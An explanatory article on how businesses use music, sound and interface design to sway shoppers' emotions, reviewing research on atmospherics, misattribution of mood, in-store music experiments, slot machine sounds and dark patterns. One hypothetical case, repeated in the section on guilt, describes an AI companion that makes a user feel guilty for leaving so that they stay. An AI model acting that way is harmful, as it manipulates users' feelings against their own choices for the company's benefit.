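# Manipulating consumers' emotions through music and interface design, and when it violates their autonomy

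## What counts as influencing a buyer through emotion?

Businesses influence buyers through emotion when they choose music, sound, wording or layout to change how people feel and, through those feelings, what they buy or how long they stay. Examples include a supermarket's background music, a booking site's countdown clock and a chatbot's reply to a user who wants to leave. Marketing researchers have studied the practice since the 1970s, mostly to learn whether it works. Philosophers and lawmakers care more about when it is a fair part of selling and when it wrongs the buyer.

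A buyer is influenced through emotion when a feeling makes them more likely to buy, or keeps them shopping longer, and someone intended that result. A shopper who finds a coat at half price will probably be pleased, but that alone doesn't count, because the low price is a reason to buy the coat whether or not it pleases anyone. A sunny morning that puts people in the mood to spend doesn't count either, because nobody designed it. Many real designs are hard to classify because they both inform buyers and affect their feelings. For example, a truthful notice that two seats remain on a flight gives the reader useful information and also makes them anxious, and it is hard to tell from outside which of these led them to buy the ticket.

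### From Muzak to the personal feed

The best-known early supplier of background music was the American company Muzak. Its founder, George Owen Squier, held 1920s patents for sending signals over electrical lines, and a utility company used the technology to deliver music to homes and charge for it on the electric bill. After free radio took over the home market, Squier turned to commercial clients in 1934 and made up the name "Muzak" from "music" and "Kodak".

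Muzak's later owners arranged the music according to a plan called Stimulus Progression. The tunes grew faster, louder and brassier for fifteen minutes. Fifteen minutes of silence followed, partly for technical reasons and partly because company-funded research had found that the breaks limited listener fatigue. The plan was supposed to speed up workers and had little to do with shoppers. In the 1980s and 1990s the company moved to popular music and to "audio architecture", meaning playlists made for a particular client. Mood Media bought Muzak in 2011, when Muzak supplied more than 300,000 American locations, and retired the name two years later.

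Kotler (1973), in *Atmospherics as a Marketing Tool*, introduced the term atmospherics, which he defines as "the effort to design buying environments to produce specific emotional effects" that make a purchase more likely. This definition does not limit the seller to producing pleasant feelings. *Be a Destination* repeats Kotler's argument that the product itself, such as a pair of shoes or a haircut, is only a small part of what the customer responds to. Customers also respond to packaging, service, advertising and images.

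Designers can take that definition literally. In *Neurophysiological study of consumer emotional reactions in a simulated multisensory retail environment*, Eremenko, Kosonogov and colleagues (2025) started from a jewellery company's description of its own shop, which assigned a set of feelings to each zone. The entrance was to be inspiring and majestic, the cashier's area calm, private and caring, and the diamond zone passionate and bold. Forty-six people rated the company's music, colours, textures and scents on scales of opposed adjectives, and the researchers used the ratings to build virtual rooms. When 27 people spent time in those rooms, their heart rate variability rose in the pleasant ones, which is a sign of relaxation. Heart rate and skin conductance showed no significant link with pleasantness. The experiment illustrates the method, but it did not measure purchases, so it cannot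 show whether the method increases sales.

A shop has to play the same music for everyone who walks in, but an app can record what each user played, skipped or lingered over and change what comes next. *Music and Economic Behavior from the Sloterdijkian Perspective on Anthropotechnics* (Moraes, 2025) reviews 53 economics papers and concludes that music's influence depends heavily on context and now passes partly through AI recommendation systems. The review is short and very broad, and it measures neither effect. Still, it describes how software can now influence the same person differently from one day to the next, depending on the mood it infers.

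### Environment, feeling, behaviour

Most research on atmospherics rests on the stimulus-organism-response model, which the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell introduced in 1974. The stimulus is anything a person can perceive in their surroundings, such as a song, a scent or a line of text. The organism is what happens inside the person when they perceive it, and the response is what they then do. Pal and Milfelner (2026), in *From Scarcity Cues and Social Proof to FoMO*, stress the middle step because people interpret the same cue differently according to their motives, mood and past experience, so nobody can predict their behaviour from the stimulus alone.

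Robert Donovan and John Rossiter first applied the model to shops in 1982, according to *How online shopping festival atmosphere promotes consumer participation in China*. They treated the store's features as stimuli, the shopper's emotional or cognitive state as the organism, and approach or avoidance as the response. Approach covers behaviour such as staying, exploring and buying, while avoidance covers wanting to leave. Later researchers applied the model to online stores, where the stimuli include both cues that help with the task of buying and cues that are only part of the surroundings.

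The model is imprecise in two places, and both affect how to read the evidence. Its middle step includes thoughts as well as feelings. A shopper may respond to a sign because it is alarming or because it is informative, so fitting a design into the model does not establish that emotion produced the effect. The last step is also broad. *Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, 2017), a statistical pooling of 66 studies of music, scent and colour, put intentions to buy or to return in the same category as money actually spent, although shoppers do not always act on their intentions. The average effects in that pool were small to medium.

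Good feelings don't always attract people, and bad ones don't always repel them. Anger is the standard exception, as Eremenko and colleagues point out, because it is unpleasant but pushes people towards whatever provoked it. Some commercial designs depend on a similar mismatch. For example, a person who feels guilty about closing an app feels worse but may stay.

### Valence and arousal

Researchers usually describe the feeling a design produces by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, which is how activated the person is, from nearly asleep to frantic. Russell set these two dimensions at right angles, so that every mood has a position on a circle around them. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, while relaxation is pleasant and low in arousal. Distress and sluggishness are both unpleasant, but distress is high in arousal and sluggishness is low.

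Even psychologists get confused by the vocabulary. In one popular version of the circle, "positive affect" means only feelings that are both pleasant and activated, which includes excitement but not plain happiness. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, checked a random sample of 140 psychology articles and found that over half of those using this version showed signs of misreading it. Marketing studies mostly avoid the problem by using the word "pleasure" for valence. They also distinguish pleasure, which is how shoppers feel, from satisfaction, which is how they judge the shop.

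Mehrabian and Russell's model had a third dimension, dominance, the sense of being in control as opposed to restricted. Many later researchers dropped it because it explained little of the variation in people's answers. In *Pleasure, arousal, dominance*, Bakker, van der Voordt and colleagues (2014) argue for restoring it, and suggest that confusion over the adjectives used in the questionnaires may have caused the poor results. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly arousing, but they differ in how much control the person feels. A measure of only pleasure and arousal could easily miss that difference in a customer whom a website is rushing.

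Music clearly illustrates the two main dimensions of emotion. *Effects of affective priming through music on the use of emotion words* reviews earlier research that links tempo with arousal and mode (major or minor) with valence. By that rule, a shop that slows its music is mostly trying to calm people, and one that switches from minor to major is trying to cheer them up.

Real listeners don't follow the rule about tempo and mode exactly. In *Colored tones of emotions*, Febbraio, De Simone and colleagues (2026) played 30-second classical excerpts to 80 people without musical training. Each excerpt was played at its original speed, 60 beats per minute slower and 60 faster. Listeners typed one word for the feeling it evoked, and the researchers used a standard lexicon to turn the words into scores. Pieces in major keys scored as more pleasant, as expected. But minor-key pieces scored higher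 on arousal, and arousal rose with tempo only in those pieces. The study used a single piece for each key, so the melody or the instruments may explain some of this. The rule is only a fair first guess about how a playlist will affect listeners.

In an interface, the stimulus might be the line "Only 2 left in stock" on a product page. If it works as the seller hopes, the visitor feels hurried and a little worried (high arousal and somewhat unpleasant valence) and responds by buying now instead of tomorrow. Pal and Milfelner distinguish scarcity, a fact about the stock, from urgency, a feeling of time pressure. A visitor can notice scarcity without feeling urgency. In their data from online customers, people who perceived more scarcity also felt much more urgency, and those who felt more urgency had a greater fear of missing out. Signs of a product's popularity had a weaker link with urgency.

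The answers about scarcity and urgency overlapped so heavily that the two authors warn against relying on the path from one to the other. Their model also ends at the fear of missing out, which is a feeling, so it doesn't show whether anyone bought anything.

### The terms of the argument

None of these terms distinguishes acceptable designs from unacceptable ones. A lullaby and a threat, for example, both have a valence and an arousal level. The moral and legal argument relies on other terms.

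A dark pattern is an interface design that uses deception, pressure or obstruction to steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. Some regulators prefer the term deceptive design. One example is a false claim that a product has almost sold out, which the European Commission's November 2026 proposal for a Digital Fairness Act would ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The stock notice above is therefore a dark pattern if the warehouse is full, but the label is much harder to apply if only two items remain, even though the visitor may react the same way in both cases.

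An emotion-aware system infers a person's emotional state from any kind of signal and adapts what it presents. Research on such systems goes back to Rosalind Picard's proposal for "affective computing", which *How Does Emotion Affect Information Communication* (Cao and Cao, 2025) describes as an attempt to recognise and simulate human emotions through algorithms. The EU's AI Act uses a narrower term, "emotion recognition system", for AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or a voice. A service that guesses a listener's mood only from their song choices is emotion-aware but falls outside the Act's definition.

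Persuasion influences people by giving them reasons they can assess, and coercion influences them by force or threat. "Manipulation" refers to influence that does neither and that people think is wrong, though philosophers dispute what makes it wrong. Calling a design manipulative therefore takes a side in that dispute, while "influence" is neutral. Autonomy, which manipulation is said to damage, is a person's capacity to govern their choices by desires and reasons that are their own.

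### Five test cases

People can agree on a definition of manipulation but disagree about how to apply it. The five cases below are simplified, but each resembles something a business could do with ordinary technology. They differ in whether the person asked for the influence, whether the system detects that person's mood, and whether the feeling is welcome.

- **(A)** A shop plays slow music to everyone. The manager hopes that calmer customers will walk more slowly and put more in their baskets. All of them can hear the music, though no sign explains why it is slow.

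- **(B)** A listener asks a streaming service for songs to lift a low mood. The service sets out to change how the listener feels, as directly as in any of the other cases, but the listener chose the goal and described the mood in so many words.

- **(C)** A service infers, unasked, that a listener is sad, and times an advert to that moment. It might draw the inference from song choices or from the sound of a voice. Every statement in the advert may be true, and the listener has no idea that the timing was anything but chance.

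- **(D)** A checkout page makes an optional offer and labels the refusal button "No, I don't like saving money". The button works, and the customer can see exactly what it does. Designers call this confirmshaming: wording the option to refuse so that choosing it feels foolish or guilty.

- **(E)** A user says goodbye to an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, and the reply makes the user feel guilty for going. It might tell them, for instance, that it will be lonely. Nothing is on sale at that moment, but the company gains if the user stays.

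## How can a feeling change what someone buys, and do they notice?

A feeling can change what someone buys in several ways. A shopper may mistake a good mood for a good opinion of a product, or may be so keyed up that an advert affects them more than usual. Some influences that look emotional may not involve feelings. An accordion tune, for example, can make someone think of France, and then of French wine, without changing their mood.

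People can also notice one part of the process and miss another. A shopper can hear the music without realising that it has cheered them up, or know they are cheerful without suspecting that their mood has raised their opinion of a pair of speakers. Shoppers who don't suspect their mood's effect on their opinion have no reason to correct for it.

### Mistaking a mood for an opinion

People often judge a thing by how they feel about it, but they can be wrong about where the feeling came from. Someone who is cheerful because the sun is out may think the cheerfulness is a reaction to whatever they are judging. Psychologists call this theory "affect as information" and the mistake "misattribution". In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) look back on the two experiments they used to introduce the theory in 1983.

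In the first experiment, students sat in a small soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives. The experimenters told some of them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told a control group nothing. They then asked the students how satisfied they were with life. Sad students reported being more satisfied if they could blame the room for their mood, and less satisfied if they had been told it made people elated.

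This counts against the main rival explanation, that a sad mood brings sad memories to mind and people judge their lives by those memories. All the sad students had just described a sad memory in detail. If the memory had produced the gloomy answers, a story about the room should have made little difference.

In the second experiment, callers pretending to be out of town telephoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked about their lives. Students reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but not if the callers had first asked, in passing, how the weather was. As in the laboratory, pointing out the source of the mood changed only the answers of people in a bad mood. Even the callers did not realize what their question about the weather had done, and remarked only that people are obviously happier when it's sunny.

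The weather finding has held up badly. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes a study that matched weather records to 90,000 answers in an Australian household survey and found practically no effect on life satisfaction. A study of about a million Americans found none either. The original effect was also implausibly large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is slightly more than the gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. These surveys tested whether people rate their lives lower when it rains but did not measure mood, so they are weak evidence on whether people misattribute the moods they do have. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may still be right.

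Gorn, Goldberg and Basu (1993) ran a test more relevant to shops in *Mood, Awareness, and Product Evaluation*. They played people pleasant or unpleasant music through stereo speakers and asked them to rate the speakers. People in a good mood gave higher ratings than people in a bad one, but the difference disappeared when the researchers made it obvious that the music had caused the mood. Speakers are an awkward product for this test, because someone who enjoys the music has some reason to rate them well. It is also unclear who corrects for a mood after noticing its cause. Gorn and colleagues concluded that only people in a good mood corrected their ratings, whereas in the 1983 experiments only people in a bad mood changed their answers.

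Mood seems to matter most when people are judging something that gives them little to react to. In *When Arousal Influences Ad Evaluation and Valence Does Not (and Vice Versa)* (Gorn, Pham and Sin, 2001), 80 students listened to pleasant or unpleasant music and then looked at an advert for an invented insurance company. One version showed a couple walking in the distance, which students in an earlier test had found emotionally vague. Students in a good mood rated this version 3.66 out of 7, and those in a bad mood rated it 3.16. The other version showed a smiling family, and mood made no reliable difference to its ratings. The difference in mood's effect between the two adverts was only marginally significant, so the pattern is plausible but not firmly established.

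A seller can't be sure whether a good mood will make people judge something more or less favorably. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people who had sat in a pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their housing, presumably because it seemed worse by comparison. Mood can also have very little effect. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports an experiment that succeeded in putting people in good and bad moods but hardly changed their answers about work, health and personality. Repeating the experiment gave the same result.

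Advertisers would prefer an effect that outlasts the mood. In 1982 Gerald Gorn reported that people were more likely to choose a pen of a particular colour if they had seen it while pleasant music played. Kellaris and Cox tried to reproduce this in three experiments, described in *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising*, and found no evidence that hearing the music once could create such a preference.

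### Amplifying a reaction that is already there

Unlike a good or bad mood, arousal strengthens whatever reaction a person was going to have. It fades slowly, and people are poor at telling what caused it, so someone still excited by one event may react more strongly to the next. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann called this excitation transfer in 1971. In a 1981 experiment that Gorn, Pham and Sin describe, men aroused by exercise or emotional material liked an attractive woman more than other men did, and an unattractive woman less.

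Gorn, Pham and Sin tested the same idea on advertising in their second experiment, with 128 students. They used four pieces of music to vary pleasantness and arousal separately. The students then saw either a happy advert showing a smiling family or a sad one about a five-year-old orphaned by a car accident. After calm music, the happy advert scored 0.92 points higher than the sad one on a seven-point scale. After arousing music, the gap was 1.56 points. Whether the music was pleasant made no difference. The gap widened mostly because the happy advert scored significantly higher after arousing music. The sad advert scored slightly lower, but the drop could easily be chance.

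Aroused students listed about as many thoughts about the advert as calm students did, averaging 3.21 against 3.16. This counts against a rival theory that arousal narrows attention, so that people form a simpler and therefore more extreme view, because aroused students should then have had fewer thoughts. Arousal also affected responses to statements such as "I like the ad" more than responses to statements such as "The ad is good", as one would expect if students were mistaking leftover excitement for their response to the advert. The researchers describe this part of the study as exploratory.

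This effect should also weaken when people notice the source of their feeling. According to Schwarz and Clore, Zillmann's work had already shown that leftover arousal affected unrelated judgements only when people did not know where it came from.

But arousal may also change what people want, and then knowing where the feeling came from may not help much. In *Sounds like a healthy retail atmospheric strategy*, Biswas, Lund and Szocs report a pilot study, two field experiments and five laboratory studies of volume. Quiet music relaxed people and led them to buy more healthy food, while loud music excited them and led to less healthy choices. Customers who realise that loud music has excited them are still excited, so they may still want the less healthy food.

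### Changing pace and the sense of time

Music can also affect how fast people move, as the manager in case A hopes. In 1982 the marketing researcher Ronald Milliman compared slow music, fast music and no music in a supermarket. According to *Effects of Music on Consumer Behavior*, shoppers moved significantly more slowly to slow music than to fast music. The slow music may have calmed them, or they may have matched their steps to the beat without any change of mood. We can't tell which happened from their walking speed.

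In *How Does Background Music Affect Dining Duration, Tips and Bill Amounts*, Malcman, Azar and colleagues (2024) observed 282 tables of one or two adults at an Italian restaurant in Tel Aviv. Diners stayed 80 minutes on average with slow music, 69 minutes with the restaurant's usual playlist and 57 minutes with fast music. The size of the bill did not differ.

A gap of 23 minutes is very large and should be treated with caution. The researchers changed the music from day to day but compared individual tables, so a few unusually busy or quiet evenings could account for part of the gap. The waiters also heard the music and may have worked faster to a quicker beat. Malcman and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of tourism and hospitality studies that found no significant effect of tempo on how long people stay.

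If people lose track of time, they may stay longer than they meant to. Earlier restaurant research found that diners underestimated their stay when the music was slow. The evidence on familiar music is less consistent. *When a few minutes sound like a lifetime* reports that people waiting with nothing to do thought less time had passed when they knew the songs. People busy with a memory task showed little or no such effect in one experiment, and in another they sometimes thought more time had passed. *The effects of music in a retail setting* (Yalch and Spangenberg, 2000) also found that familiar music made time seem longer during simulated shopping. A shop that plays well-known songs could therefore make queueing feel shorter but browsing feel longer.

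It's hard for people to notice that music is making them walk more slowly than they would in silence. Misjudging how much time has passed is easier to correct, because a diner can look at a watch without suspecting that the music caused the mistake.

### Bringing a product to mind

The best-known experiment on music and shopping probably has little to do with emotion. For *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999) set up a display of French and German wines in a British supermarket and played French or German music from it on alternate days for two weeks. They expected the music to remind shoppers of what they knew about each country and so lead them to choose its wine. The display had four wines from each country, marked with flags and matched for price and sweetness. The New York Times (1997) reports that the researchers swapped the positions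 of the bottles halfway through.

On days with French music, shoppers bought 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German, The Spokesman-Review reported. On days with German music, they bought 12 bottles of French wine and 22 of German, so the French share fell from 83% to 35%. The study had no days without music, so the figures can't show whether the French music attracted people to French wine, the German music drew them away from it, or both.

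Most of the buyers seem not to have noticed the influence. About half of them agreed to answer questions, and only 6 of those 44 said that the music had affected their choice. *The Effects of Ethnically Congruent Music on Eye Movements and Food Choice* (Peng-Li, Chan and colleagues, 2020) instead reports that 98% did not mention the music. The two figures probably come from different questions, one about why people had bought the wine and one about the music itself.

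If the sales counts are right, the music determined the choice of about half the bottles, and many buyers would have chosen the same wine either way. Those people were correct to say that the music hadn't affected them, so neither figure shows that nearly everyone was mistaken. But only 6 out of 44 said that it had affected them, which is far less than half, so many of the others were either wrong or unwilling to say. The psychologist Vladimir Konecni told The Spokesman-Review that some might not want to admit it.

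Anyone standing at the display could hear an accordion, but most did not connect it with the bottle they chose. The Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* is misleading in presenting the result as new support for subliminal advertising, because a subliminal message is one that people cannot consciously perceive.

The effect itself is uncertain. *Wine psychology*, a review, notes that this famous result rests on only 82 bottles, though it also mentions a more recent laboratory study that found a similar effect. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) reports that when other researchers repeated the experiment with 435 visitors to a wine shop, the music had no significant effect on what people bought. Specialist shop customers may be more likely to know what they want, but the larger study is still a reason to doubt that the effect is usually as big as it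 was in the supermarket.

Peng-Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect under controlled conditions. They showed Chinese and Danish students 20 menus, each with two Eastern and two Western dishes, while a Chinese zither or a jazz guitar played quietly. Chinese students chose Eastern dishes 55% of the time with the zither and 48% with the guitar. Danish students chose Western dishes 57% of the time with the guitar and 48% with the zither. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, but one person's 20 choices are probably similar, so the result is less certain than it appears. The students only clicked on pictures and did not buy or eat anything.

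The Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior* describes a related study, which found that music had more effect on people whose minds were busy with something else. That fits the idea that people can set an association aside if they have attention to spare. Schwarz and Clore likewise note that people stop relying on a thought once they realise that an unrelated task put it in their heads. The supermarket researchers could have tested this by pointing out the music to some shoppers before they chose, but they did not. Even then, a shopper who realised why French wine came to mind might have decided that it was a good idea anyway.

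People also associate music with things other than countries. In *The influence of background music on shopping behavior*, Areni and Kim (1993) found that customers in an American wine shop chose more expensive bottles, but not more of them, when the shop played classical music instead of chart hits. They attributed this to how well the music suited the setting. A feeling of sophistication could have contributed, but so could the thought that classical music goes with expensive things.

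### Making a loss sound like a win

Sound can also mislead people about what has just happened. Many slot machines let a player bet on several lines at once. A player who bets a dollar and gets 30 cents back has lost 70 cents, but the machine flashes and plays a winning tune. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

In *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines* (2015), Mike Dixon and colleagues at the University of Waterloo varied the sound that followed spins that paid back less than the bet. Some players heard the usual celebratory sounds, some heard nothing and others heard an unpleasant sound. Most players who heard the celebratory sounds later classified these spins as wins, and they overestimated how often they had come out ahead. Players who heard the unpleasant sound classified the spins correctly and gave accurate estimates.

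How much emotion contributes is less clear. In an earlier study by Dixon's group, players' skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose about as much after disguised losses as after real wins. In the 2015 experiment, the skin conductance response to disguised losses was closer to the response to ordinary losses, though players' heart rates slowed as they did after wins. Players could also learn that the tune means "win" and miscount without feeling any thrill.

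The machine displays both the bet and the payout, so players have the information they need to notice the trick. The group that heard the unpleasant sound answered accurately, which suggests that the mistake disappears when the feedback matches the result. But everyone played a fixed number of spins, so the experiment couldn't show whether the celebration keeps people gambling for longer.

### Hurry, guilt and the fear of missing out

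Background music tends to produce moods, whereas a countdown clock or a guilt-inducing button produces an emotion with an obvious object. Schwarz and Clore write that people are "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something. Because an emotion usually comes with a known cause, people are less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else.

That makes these designs easier to notice but not necessarily easier to resist. A customer who sees "No, I don't like saving money" knows which words made them feel foolish. Someone who tries to leave an AI companion and reads that it will be lonely knows why they feel guilty. In the speaker experiment, people could dismiss their mood once they knew that it had nothing to do with the speakers' quality. Guilt about leaving does concern the user's choice, so knowing its source gives them no such easy reason to ignore it, and they have to decide whether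 it is justified.

These feelings could affect a choice by making people decide sooner, because accepting the offer, staying in the conversation or buying before the clock runs out ends the discomfort. High arousal might also leave people less able to think. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that aroused people concentrate on a few important cues and neglect the rest. Pham found in 1996 that arousal made people rely more on the parts of an advert that seemed most informative.

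There is little direct evidence that these feelings shorten deliberation. Arousing music did not reduce the number of thoughts students had about the insurance advert, but every student saw the advert for 40 seconds, so none could cut their deliberation short. Pal and Milfelner's survey on scarcity and urgency did not time anyone's decision. Even a calm customer would hurry to meet a deadline, so an experiment to isolate the effect of emotion would have to give everyone the same deadline and vary only how anxious it made them.

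Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may influence unrelated judgements most once it has faded into a general irritation that the person no longer connects with its cause. If guilt and feeling rushed fade in the same way, a customer who recognised the pressure at one checkout could still judge the next few things they look at in a mood they can't explain.

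## Does background music make people spend more?

Background music sometimes changes how much people spend, but usually not by much, and researchers disagree about which kind of music increases sales more. The manager in case A, who plays slow music hoping customers will buy more, is relying on an idea that comes largely from research in one supermarket. Later experiments have found gains in sales under particular conditions, such as in a crowded shop, but the largest of them found no significant difference in sales between slow and fast music.

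### The supermarket that sold 38% more

Ronald Milliman's 1982 experiment found that supermarket shoppers walked more slowly to slow music. Over nine weeks, the supermarket also took in more money with slow music than with fast. People quote the increase as 38%, but not always correctly. *The science of music in business*, a web page from Activaire, a company that supplies music to businesses, credits the figure to Milliman's 1982 article but says it comes from restaurants. Milliman didn't publish his study of a restaurant until 1986.

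A nine-week experiment in one supermarket is weak evidence for such a large effect. Everyone who shopped on a given day heard the same music, so the experiment had at most 63 days to compare, however many customers came in. Sales also vary from day to day with factors such as paydays, weather and special offers. If slow music raised a typical supermarket's sales by anything like 38%, later researchers should have found the effect easy to detect again.

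Duncan Herrington (1996), in *Effects of music in service environments*, found that neither the tempo nor the volume of music had any observable effect on how much time or money supermarket shoppers spent. The study had only 140 shoppers, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues (2012) found that slow music increased sales in three department stores over four weeks, especially if it sounded sad. According to Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman (2025), in *Background Music in Retail*, these two studies and one other supermarket test were the only earlier field experiments on tempo and sales in shops.

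### Fast music in a crowded shop

Fast music is sometimes a better choice for shops than slow music. *An Upbeat Crowd* (Knoeferle, Paus and Vossen, 2017) reports an experiment in which fast music increased spending, but only when shops were crowded. According to BI Norwegian Business School (2017), where Knoeferle works, the experiment took place in six small grocery shops in Oslo for four hours a day, six days a week, over six weeks in 2014. The shops played fast, catchy songs by artists such as Lady Gaga and Taylor Swift, calm ballads, or no music at all, and the researchers tracked how busy each shop was.

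Customers spent least when the shop was nearly empty. They spent more as it filled up, then less again once it became too crowded. Fast music counteracted the drop in crowded shops. According to the press release *Lively tunes boost sales in crowded stores* (2017), which reports a sample of 43,676 baskets, the average basket in a crowded shop was worth about 8% more with fast music than with no music. Customers bought more items, not more expensive ones. Ballads made no difference in crowded shops, and neither kind of music made any difference in quiet or moderately busy ones.

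Knoeferle suggests that intense music makes a packed shop feel like a fun place instead of one to escape from. That would resemble the misattribution described earlier, with shoppers mistaking the agitation they feel in a crowd for excitement, but receipts don't record what shoppers felt.

The number of baskets makes the result look more certain than it is, because the data cover 216 shop-days (six shops over 36 days) and everyone in a shop at the same time heard the same song. The researchers controlled the music but not the crowds. People who shop at the busiest times may differ from those who come in mid-morning, perhaps because they are hungry or on their way home from work. Those differences, rather than the crowding, may explain why they respond to fast music.

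In 2023 Carl-Philip Ahlbom and colleagues reported field experiments in which music increased grocery sales on weekdays but not at weekends. They suggested that people are more tired during the working week, so a pleasant song helps them more.

### A test in 140 shops

Krywuczky and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest field experiment on music tempo. It took place in all 140 of a beauty retailer's shops in the Netherlands over six weeks in March and April 2024. Half the shops played slow music and half played fast music, using playlists that a music company designed to differ only in tempo.

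To make the two groups comparable, the researchers first sorted the shops into the retailer's four types (high-traffic, local core, regional core and premium). They then randomly assigned half the shops of each type to slow music and half to fast music. They repeated this assignment, a method called re-randomisation, until the groups' average turnover in the same weeks of the previous year differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

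After adjustment for the type of shop and its past turnover, weekly turnover was an estimated 7.3 units lower in shops with slow music than in shops with fast music, with a standard error of 17.1 and a p-value of 0.67. The units are euros divided by a number that the retailer kept secret. A difference this small could easily be chance.

Tempo could still have an effect. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about −41 to +26 units (−7.3 ± 1.96 × 17.1). Under the researchers' model, a high-traffic shop took roughly 490 units a week and the other types roughly 200, ignoring a small adjustment for past turnover. A gain of 26 units would be about 5% for a high-traffic shop and 13% for one of the others, and a loss of 41 units would be about 8% or 20%. The experiment makes an effect like Milliman's very unlikely in this chain, but it can't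 rule out a gain of a few per cent, which would be valuable to a retailer.

Once shop type was controlled for in this model, a shop's turnover in the same weeks a year earlier predicted almost nothing about its current turnover. This is odd, because past turnover should be an excellent predictor. If the result is right, matching the groups on past turnover did little to make them comparable, and the experiment relied mostly on the random assignment and the sorting by type.

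The researchers' positive finding concerns members of the retailer's loyalty scheme. Member Sales Participation, which they describe as the sales attributed to members, was 3.6 points higher in shops with slow music (p = 0.013, 95% interval about 0.8 to 6.4). They conclude that slow music increases sales to loyal customers, perhaps because these customers come to browse while others want to find one item and leave.

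That conclusion depends on whether the member measure is a sum of money or a share of sales, and it looks more like a share. The high-traffic shops took in more than twice as much as the others but scored between 12 and 21 points lower on this measure. Shops with higher past turnover also scored slightly lower. Members' total spending would normally be higher in shops that sell more, but their share of sales could easily be lower because busy locations attract more passers-by who have never joined the scheme. The measure can't be a plain percentage, because the model's values for some types of shop go above 100. The retailer may have rescaled it, as it did the euro figures.

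If it is a share, it can rise without members spending any more. Suppose members account for 60 of every 100 euros a shop takes, and slow music raises their share to 62%. If the shop still takes 100 euros, members have spent two euros more and everyone else two euros less. If the shop takes only 96 euros, members have spent slightly less than before, despite their larger share. The share would also rise if more customers signed up or remembered to show their card. Krywuczky and colleagues also analysed new memberships and turnover per customer, but left out the results for lack of space.

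Their follow-up analysis compared the six weeks of the experiment with earlier weeks in the same shops. The member measure fell by about 4 points in shops with fast music and by less than half a point in shops with slow music. So another possible explanation is that slow music did nothing while fast music put members off or attracted other customers. The experiment had no group of shops that played their usual music or none at all, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

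### Longer meals and the same bill

Milliman's second study, in 1986, covered 1,382 customers at one restaurant. Slow music led diners to stay longer and spend more on alcohol. Malcman and colleagues point out that Milliman collected data only on Fridays and Saturdays and ignored how many people sat at each table. A party of six will probably stay longer and drink more than a couple whatever the music, so a few large groups on slow-music nights could have affected the result.

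Caldwell and Hibbert also found that slow music increased spending on food and drink. Krywuczky and colleagues list two papers by the pair, from 1999 and 2002, each with 62 customers at one restaurant. The matching numbers suggest that both papers describe the same diners, in which case they should count as one small study.

Malcman and colleagues' experiment in Tel Aviv was much larger, but the extra time didn't lead to a bigger bill. The average table spent 207 shekels with slow music, 209 with the usual playlist and 197 with fast music. Those averages are compatible with slow music changing the bill by anything from −9 to +29 shekels compared with fast music, or about −5% to +15%. The true range is wider, because the music changed only from day to day. Like the Dutch shop studies, the experiment could have missed an effect that mattered to the business.

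Fast music could still earn a restaurant more money when people are queueing for tables, because it can serve more of them in an evening even though nobody spends more. Tables emptied sooner with fast music and brought in about 3.4 shekels per occupied minute, against 2.6 with slow music. Tips were also about 2 shekels higher with fast music than with the usual playlist, but only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the size of the bill.

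Sullivan's (2002) restaurant study, *The impact of pitch, volume and tempo on the atmospheric effects*, found a significant effect only for volume. It compared loud with soft music, fast with slow, and popular with unpopular, and also tested having no music. According to Krywuczky and colleagues, the sample was ten groups of customers, which is far too few to show that the other features don't matter.

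### Volume, fit and who picks the songs

Volume seems to affect what people buy, but not necessarily how much they spend. In Biswas and colleagues' experiments, quiet music increased sales of healthy food compared with both silence and loud music. The comparison with silence suggests that the difference isn't only due to loud music putting people off healthy food. But a customer who swaps a burger for a salad may spend more, less or the same, so a manager can't assume that turning the volume down will raise takings.

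The largest recent gain in a field experiment came from choosing songs that suit the business. *Effects of Brand-Fit Music on Consumer Behavior* (Daunfeldt, Rudholm and Sporre, 2017) tested playlists in 16 restaurants of a chain in and around Stockholm. Revenue was 9.1% higher when the restaurants played only songs that fitted the brand than when they played songs picked for not fitting. Some or all of the difference could come from unsuitable songs driving customers away, so the result doesn't show that adding well-chosen music increases revenue by 9.1%.

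The researchers ran that test with Soundtrack Your Brand, a company that provides music for businesses and would benefit from a positive result. The finding still counts as evidence, but an independent team should repeat the test.

Badly chosen music can apparently reduce sales too. In *Effects of employees' opportunities to influence in-store music on sales* (Daunfeldt, Moradi and colleagues, 2021), sales fell by 6% when shop staff could influence what was playing. Nearly all of the drop came from women's clothing. In interviews, the researchers found that the staff had very different tastes, changed songs often and preferred high-intensity music. They conclude that owners might want to limit the staff's control. The experiment varied who had a say in the music, not the music itself, so it can't show whether the intensity, the frequent changes or something else caused the drop. For example,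 staff who were busy choosing songs may have paid less attention to customers.

### Music in online shops

Online shops could test music more easily than physical ones because they can play different music to different visitors at the same time. Lehr (2023), in *The Influence of Audible Stimuli on Consumers in E-Commerce Environments*, did this in a German company's online shop by adding product videos and running three experiments in a row, varying the genre, tempo and loudness of the videos' music. The outcome measured was conversion, which means a visitor doing what the site is there for, such as placing an order.

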